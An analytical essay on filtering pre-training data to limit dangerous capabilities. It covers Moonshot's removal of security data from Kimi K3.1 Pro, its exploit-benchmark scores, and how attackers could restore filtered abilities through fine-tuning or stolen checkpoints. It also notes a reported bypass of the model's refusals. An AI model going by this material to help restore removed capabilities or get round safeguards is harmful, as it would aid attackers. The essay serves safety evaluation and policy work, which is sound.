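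Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

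The released model was then tested alongside a checkpoint trained with the same recipe but with the security data left in. According to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), the in-house test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to write an exploit that lets it run any code it chooses inside an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden string to prove it succeeded. It has three attempts and no strict limit on time or text.

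The checkpoint with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The share of that gain that the removal prevented is

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17,

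or about a sixth. Most of the improvement apparently came from general skill at programming and at long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works best against precise knowledge. Exploiting a flaw requires some specialised knowledge, but much of the work consists of reading code and testing ideas, and a good programmer needs those skills too.

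The removal looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. The number of attempts also affects the picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)³.

If every task is equally hard and K3 also had three attempts, the three scores correspond to success rates per attempt of 54.4% with the security data, 42.5% without it and 12.6% for K3. By this measure, removing the data prevented about 28% of the gain, not 17%. But under the same assumptions, the released model would need only five attempts, instead of three, to exceed 90.5%. The true number could be higher, because real tasks vary in difficulty and extra attempts don't help with a task the model can never solve. Still, a filter that mainly lowers the success rate of each attempt gives little protection against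 attackers who can keep trying.

### A release rule based on other models

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company considers K3.1 Pro less capable in this area than closed models that had been public for at least three months, and it didn't use a capability threshold to justify the release. It also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

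A drop of 9.5 points can matter a great deal under a rule like this. According to Constantin, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Kimi would have scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek with the security data, but scored 4.7 points lower without it. Removing the data therefore changed which model was better at hacking, even though Kimi remained very capable by any ordinary standard.

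If a framework instead used an absolute threshold, such as requiring stronger safeguards at 60% on this test, both versions would need them. It wouldn't matter whether "pre-mitigation" meant 81.0% or 90.5%.

Moonshot's rule also has the weakness Wallace and colleagues warned about. A model can stay behind the frontier and still be dangerous, and every release by a competitor makes the next one easier to justify. Maier calls Moonshot's argument serious but points out that outsiders cannot check its main comparison, which is with closed models on an internal benchmark.

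### How much can an attacker restore?

Moonshot removed the data late in training, so it could make its comparison without pretraining a model with trillions of weights a second time. But K3.1 Pro probably retains anything K3 learned about security during its own pretraining. K3 is also an open-weight model, so an attacker who distrusts the filtered version could start from K3 and train it on security tasks, though matching K3.1 Pro's general skills would take far more work.

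Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the ability that Moonshot tried to weaken. When Moonshot trained with the missing data, the model scored 90.5%, so an attacker with similar resources could probably get close to that score by adding the data back. It is still unclear how much of the 9.5 points someone could recover for $1,000 or $1 million. Suitable data may be easier to find than it is in biology, because hacking competitions publish many of their challenges. Wallace and colleagues got poor results with such challenges, but this is only weak evidence that the attack would fail, since gpt-oss was a much less capable model and its developer hadn't removed security tasks from its training.

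The model's size is some protection against amateurs. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes one byte, they require 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and fine-tuning usually needs more. A well-funded group could easily rent that many chips, but an amateur might find it easier to make a few more attempts with the unmodified model.

The weights are on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face, so outsiders can investigate the model. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model's refusals are easy to get around. One should therefore expect an attacker to have at least the model's as-trained capability, but this finding doesn't test the data removal.

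A good outside test of the removal would start with a benchmark that Moonshot didn't design. The US standards agency NIST has published a score of 32% for K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps of developing an exploit. That is close to K3's 33.3% on Moonshot's test, although the tests differ and the similarity may be a coincidence. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would show whether a similar jump in ability appears on an outside test. Testers could then fine-tune the model on security tasks and measure how quickly its score rises. But they couldn't repeat Moonshot's comparison with the 90.5% checkpoint unless Moonshot gave them access to it.

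### What each developer left out

The table compares the evidence for the three models using this reference's three readings of pre-mitigation capability.

| Model | As-trained capability | Recoverable capability | Unfiltered counterpart | Developer's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss | Measured and published | Measured and published for a seven-figure attack, but without restoring the filtered documents | Estimated from o4-mini, for the halved datasets only | Below High in biology and cybersecurity |
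| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tested and compared with other models | Unclear | Unclear | Less capable than Mythos Preview in cybersecurity |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% on an in-house test | No published figure | 90.5% on the same test | Doesn't extend the cyber frontier; no threshold applied |

OpenAI's choice suited its release decision better than Moonshot's did. A developer releasing weights most needs to know what people can do with them, and it can learn that without knowing exactly what its filter achieved. Moonshot's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to filter the next model the same way. It gives other developers a realistic idea of how much hacking ability they can remove while keeping a model good at programming, which so far doesn't seem to be much.

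The hardest problem for a safety framework arises when the scores with and without the filter fall on either side of a threshold, as in the invented example. Neither case posed this problem. OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High even after attacking it, and the halved data seemed to make little difference. Moonshot had two clearly different scores but no threshold to compare them with. A developer with a more effective filter and a fixed threshold would have to decide which score counts.

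## Should a filtered model's score decide which safeguards it needs?

Suppose the developer in the invented example asks its safety panel to treat the score of 45 as final. The model is below the threshold of 60, so the developer could leave out the extra security, classifiers and access checks that a score of 72 would have required. The argument for agreeing has three premises:

1. A capability threshold exists to identify models that could help someone cause serious harm.
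2. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't give that help.
3. Testing has shown that likely attackers can't restore the knowledge.

### Does the argument work?

The first premise fits how companies write their thresholds. Anthropic defined its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying them. That definition depends only on what the model can do, regardless of why.

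But reaching a threshold also affects how well a company guards the weights, as it does under the ASL-3 standard that Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes. So a model has to count as one that "could help" if it could do so after somebody steals and retrains it.

The second premise is true of facts that the model has to recall, but a complicated project requires more than facts. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a team using an unfiltered model has a 90% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all of them is

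0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Now suppose four steps depend on knowledge that a filter removed, which lowers the team's chance on each of those to 30%. Its overall chance falls to

0.9¹⁶ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.15%,

which is about 80 times lower. If web search then raises the chance on those four steps to 85%, the overall chance returns to about 9.7%, and the filter has prevented only a fifth of the successes. Real steps aren't independent and these numbers are only an illustration, but the same filter could look decisive in an offline test and nearly useless in one with search.

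In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues expected a model with a search tool to add little to what its user could do, because the user could search too. O'Brien (2026) now considers this a mistake, made when people mostly used models as chatbots. O'Brien can code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that automate experiments around the clock. Laboratory work may be different, since an agent can check its code in seconds but can't see what went wrong in a flask. Even so, the second premise is safe to rely on only if the low score comes from tests of long tasks, with the tools an attacker would have.

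The third premise has the weakest support. Nobody has published such a test on a filtered model that would have exceeded a threshold without filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues undid the filtering of their protein models with very few resources. O'Brien now says that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that the 2025 paper painted "a too rosy picture".

A developer could still show that the premise holds for a particular model and kind of attacker. For the invented model, it holds for attackers with $1,000, who can raise the score only to 52, but not for attackers with $1 million, who can raise it to 68. A developer that relies on this premise is basing its decision on recoverable capability rather than on the filtered model's score of 45.

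### Paying developers to filter

There is also a practical argument for counting a filter's effect, because developers won't filter if they gain nothing from it. Suppose a filter would bring a model below the threshold. If the filter's effect doesn't count, the developer still needs the safeguards required above the threshold, and also bears the burden of filtering, including the loss of useful scientific knowledge from the model. If the effect does count, the developer bears only the burden of filtering, so it has a reason to filter whenever that is smaller than the burden of the safeguards.

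This is a good argument for giving some credit, but not for basing it on as-trained capability. A developer that only had to lower its as-trained score would choose the cheapest filter that took it from 72 to 59, even if an afternoon of fine-tuning could reverse that. If the credit depended on recoverable capability, the developer would have a reason to pay for a filter that is harder to undo.

Some developers filter without this kind of credit. Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training although it applied no threshold that the lower score could help it avoid. A developer of open-weight models has another reason to filter, because few other safeguards survive release, and it may also get good publicity. AsiaOne reported in a headline that Moonshot "curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model". O'Brien argues that one could plausibly call this safetywashing (getting a reputation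 for safety without doing much to earn it), because the measured reduction was small and the headline didn't mention that. The publicity came from announcing the filter, so it would have been much the same however well the filter worked.

### Objections to counting the filter

One objection is that a filter can avoid the scrutiny that other safeguards receive, as it can under OpenAI's 2025 framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that leading developers have committed to researching, implementing and validating their mitigations. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so.

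Regulators can demand evidence about the filter and still count its effect, which is roughly what the European Code of Practice does. They would have to decide which gaps in a model's knowledge need explaining, because every model has some. One possible rule is to require a report when a model scores far below what its general ability would predict. If unfiltered models of similar general ability average 70 on the invented scale, a developer would have to explain a score of 45. A weak model expected to score 44 wouldn't need a special report. This rule would also catch accidental gaps, such as those left when a paywall keeps papers out of the training data.

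Another objection is that a thief could take other things the company has, such as Moonshot's checkpoint trained with the security data left in. Bowen and colleagues warn that the risk of theft is especially acute for organisations that handle several versions of a model or keep versions without mitigations for research. If the developer also stores the documents its filter removed, a thief could steal them and use them to retrain the filtered model, without having to sort the dangerous papers from billions of harmless pages.

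None of this makes the released model more dangerous, but it does mean the company should rate and protect each checkpoint separately, and guard the removed documents as carefully as it would guard a model trained on them. Theft of the unfiltered recipe is less of a worry, because a thief would need to do another pretraining run to use it. The recipe matters more for the company's own future models, because a manager who wants better biology scores could order the next run without the filter.

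A low score can also go out of date if the company adds a search tool, fine-tunes the model for hospitals or lets customers train it on their own data. Bowen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the data. They were worried about customers removing refusals, but a customer could also use this kind of service to teach a filtered model the missing subject without having the weights.

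Developers can address most of this problem by attaching conditions to the score. For example, a score of 45 might apply only while the model has no search or customer fine-tuning. But someone has to notice each change, and ten small updates could together restore a good deal of the biology knowledge that filtering removed, even if none of them seemed worth a new test.

The last objection is that developers could filter out only the material a test covers. If a subject contains 10,000 important facts and a test covers 500 of them, a developer that removed only those 500 from the training data could bring the score down to chance while leaving 95% of the facts in the model. This is the reverse of the familiar problem of companies training on test questions to raise their scores.

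It can happen to some extent without any intent to cheat. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of suspicious terms, their main test and the documents for their attack from the same project, WMDP. This was a reasonable choice for a first experiment, but it leaves some doubt about whether the results hold for dangerous biology that WMDP didn't cover.

Outside testers can guard against deliberate cheating fairly well by keeping their questions secret. They can also measure how well the model predicts the text of papers on parts of the subject that no public test covers. If a model fails every question about one group of viruses but predicts papers on a closely related group unusually well, it probably has a narrow gap in its knowledge rather than a general lack of it.

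### Is filtering worth its cost for a closed model?

These objections matter less if hardly anyone wants to filter. In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company decided that filtering wasn't the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that filtering's main attraction is that nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or theft if the model can't help with weapons. But Anthropic found that removing only material directly about weapons had fairly small effects, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Making the model unhelpful for weapons would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that it became much less useful to scientists.

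Search tools made the problem worse. Anthropic also tried filtering what a model could find through its own research, but this didn't give enough assurance against misuse. Jerry Wei prefers classifiers that screen requests and answers, because Anthropic can adapt them to different threats and update them quickly when someone finds a new attack.

A researcher who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* replied that these conclusions were useful but came without the details needed to judge them. Jerry Wei didn't say whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, whether it had replaced the removed text with harmless biology text, or whether it had tested the models on textbook questions or on long tasks designed by experts. It also wasn't clear which results came from full experiments and which Anthropic had extrapolated from simpler ones.

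Others in the debate asked how Jerry Wei's account fitted with the more encouraging results that Chen and colleagues had published from the same company in August 2025. The two may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues' filter removed only about a third of the knowledge that a multiple-choice test could detect, and a model that keeps the other two-thirds could still be nearly as helpful to someone planning an attack. Another participant said that Anthropic had filtered some weapons data for Claude Opus 4 in the hope of keeping it below the ASL-3 threshold, but that the model hadn't ended up clearly below it. If that is right, Anthropic once hoped that filtering would reduce the safeguards a model needed.

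One participant took the objection about search further, arguing that even a perfect filter can't stop a model from reading dangerous papers online, so the developer also needs either monitoring or a model that won't misuse what it finds. If either of these is reliable, the developer no longer needs the filter.

That argument depends heavily on the word "reliable". Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 100, and a filter makes four out of five of the resulting answers useless. Then only one harmful request in 500 gets a useful answer. This estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who can get past the classifier can probably also get the model to read the missing papers. But the argument fails completely for stolen weights, because the thief runs the model without the company's monitoring and a filter may be one of the few obstacles left.

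The researcher from the *Deep Ignorance* team also suggested a way to reduce the cost. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get a version with a general knowledge of biology, perhaps up to the first year of a doctorate. Registered biologists would get a version trained further on the removed documents. In making the second version, the developer would also learn how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge, which is one point on the R(b) curve. The developer would then have to guard that version as carefully as any other model with dangerous knowledge.

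For a closed model with good classifiers and well-protected weights, Jerry Wei is probably right that removing most of biology from the training data does more harm than good. The case for a narrow filter is better because its drawbacks are small, even if its benefits are small too. Wei also thinks the tradeoff could be different for material with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how developers control AI systems they don't trust. Wei's preferred alternatives don't work for open weights, and O'Brien argues that developers should invest in new ways to make models resist tampering, since even aggressive filtering won't remain effective as models improve.

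### Which score suits which decision

A company has to make several decisions about a filtered model, and the same score doesn't suit all of them.

| Decision | Most useful reading | Score for the invented model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well to protect the weights from theft | Recoverable capability, for a capable thief | 68 |
| Which safeguards users of an API should face | As-trained capability, with the tools that users get | 45 without search |
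| Whether to publish the weights | Recoverable capability, for the best-funded group likely to share its work | 68 |
| What to prepare for in the next model | Capability of the unfiltered counterpart | 72 |
| What to tell the public | All three, with the attacker's budget | 45, 52–68 and 72 |

The case for letting the filtered model's score decide is strongest for API access, because API users normally can't retrain the model. If the model still scores 45 with search and good prompting, strict biology classifiers would block students and doctors to prevent help that the model can't give. The developer should leave a margin in case users find better prompts. If it offers fine-tuning, it should also test what a customer could achieve through that service with its checks on training data in place.

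A security team should use the 68, because a thief can retrain the model, unless a better model is already free to download.

Many frameworks use one threshold to decide on both security and deployment safeguards. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for instance, stronger security and stronger deployment safeguards came together. This is a problem for the invented model, which needs the stronger security much more. OpenAI's 2023 framework had separate ratings for security and deployment, which was better in principle. A company could keep a single threshold of 60 and compare it with recoverable capability when deciding on security and with as-trained capability when deciding on use through an API.

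The decision to publish weights calls for even more caution, because the developer can't take them back and attacks get cheaper. If the cost of the $1 million attack halved every year, it would fall below $1,000 after ten years:

$1,000,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ $977.

By then, an amateur could raise the model's score to 68. Better free models would probably exist too, which limits how much that matters. But a developer setting its test budget should consider what attackers will be able to spend while the model is still worth misusing.

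For forecasting, the developer mostly needs to know how fast its recipe is improving, and filtered models' scores can hide this. Suppose the filtered model scores 45 in biology and its predecessor, made with a weaker filter, scored 44, while their unfiltered counterparts scored 72 and 55. The filtered score rose by only one point, but the unfiltered score rose by 17, so the recipe is improving quickly. A mistake in the next filter could then produce a model far over the threshold, so the developer would need to have the other safeguards ready before training finished. A company committed to filtering should also track its filtered models' scores over time, since those can cross a threshold too.

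Bowen and colleagues similarly recommend testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests even if it couldn't fulfil them, because the result indicates whether the company's methods will be good enough for a more capable model. For the same reason, a developer could attack a filter on a small, harmless model to find out how long it lasts, before relying on it in a larger model.

The public instead needs to understand what a company is claiming. Readers could easily take the true statement "The model scored 45" to mean that the weights would be harmless in anyone's hands. "The model would have scored 72" is also true, but it could frighten people about a model that nobody made. The most informative short statement would be something like "This model scores 45 because we filtered its training data, and we could raise its score to 68 by spending $1 million."

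### Publishing results in pairs

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI proposed in March 2025 that companies report safety tests from both before and after mitigation. In their survey, OpenAI had done this for o1. Anthropic had tested dangerous capabilities in versions that rarely refused but hadn't reported results for the released models. Google had reported only on the released version of Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to released models.

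In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated the proposal with four models. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the WMDP test. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, used another model to select the unsafe ones, and counted how often each model complied. They chose limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance.

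| Model | Chemistry score | Compliance | What the two results suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Offer it through an API and guard the weights |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Improve its safeguards before deploying it |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | It may be safe even as open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | It may be safe even as open weights |

The comparison of o1 and GPT-4o is a good argument for reporting capability and compliance together. The two models have about the same chemistry scores but differ in how readily they help, which readers would miss if a company published only the scores. If it published only compliance, o1 would look similar to Gemini, even though o1 would be much more useful to someone who stole the model.

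The exact placements mean less. Bowen and colleagues call the limits arbitrary, and if the limit for knowledge were 80%, all four models would be acceptable on that measure. Only 39 open-ended questions remained after the selection, so a compliance rate of 15% is about six answers. Treating the questions as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 39) ≈ 11 percentage points,

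which means that a model measured at 15% could well be over the 20% limit. GPT-4o also wrote the requests it was tested on, and it may have favoured wording that it was willing to answer.

A more basic limitation is that Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without refusals, so they used the released models as proxies. The multiple-choice questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused them, so the scores should be reasonable lower bounds on what each model knew. In a further experiment, removing most refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models left their chemistry scores about the same, which supports using released models as proxies.

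For a filtered model, the same proxy would estimate only as-trained capability. If filtering had kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score down to 55%, we couldn't conclude from that score that it might be safe as open weights, because nobody had tried to teach it the missing chemistry. A paired report on the invented model, with scores of 45 and 5, would also leave out the filter's effect, and OpenAI's old ratings could too.

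Bowen and colleagues do ask companies to test whether attackers can get around their mitigations, including through access to the weights. Applied to a filter, that request would fill the largest gap. A useful report on a filtered model would need:

- the score without refusals, both with and without search
- the score after fine-tuning at two or more stated budgets, including an attempt with the removed documents
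- an estimate of the unfiltered counterpart's score, with the method and its margin of error
- a description of the filter, including how much it removed, which languages it covered and how much it probably missed
- the changes to the model or its tools that would require new tests

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the internet's many languages among the things that make filtering difficult. A filter that reliably removes certain facts in English may leave the same facts in the training data in Russian or Chinese.

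Existing evidence usually covers only part of this list. Developers of open-weight biological models such as Evo 2 rely on filtering to prevent misuse, as Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on the viral genomes that its developers left out. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back. Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of with-and-without comparison that Moonshot published.

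Requiring every developer to train a full unfiltered counterpart would be a mistake, because it would double the cost of pretraining and create a more dangerous model just to measure it. Training small pairs of filtered and unfiltered models is much cheaper. A participant in the debate over Jerry Wei's comments estimated that training a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, so a developer could train several pairs of increasing size and extrapolate to the full-size unfiltered model's score. The estimate would be rough, especially for abilities that appear only in large models, but even a range such as 65 to 80 would show that the filter was keeping the hypothetical model below the threshold.

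Some of this information could help attackers, particularly the choice of documents and the training settings that restored the most knowledge. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies publish, at a minimum, whether a model crosses each threshold, and give sensitive details to government institutes. The institutes would write public summaries, and would also have access to versions without mitigations. For a filtered model, an institute would need the weights or a secure way to fine-tune them, and preferably the removed documents too. The institute could then run the attack itself instead of relying on the company's account of how hard it had tried.
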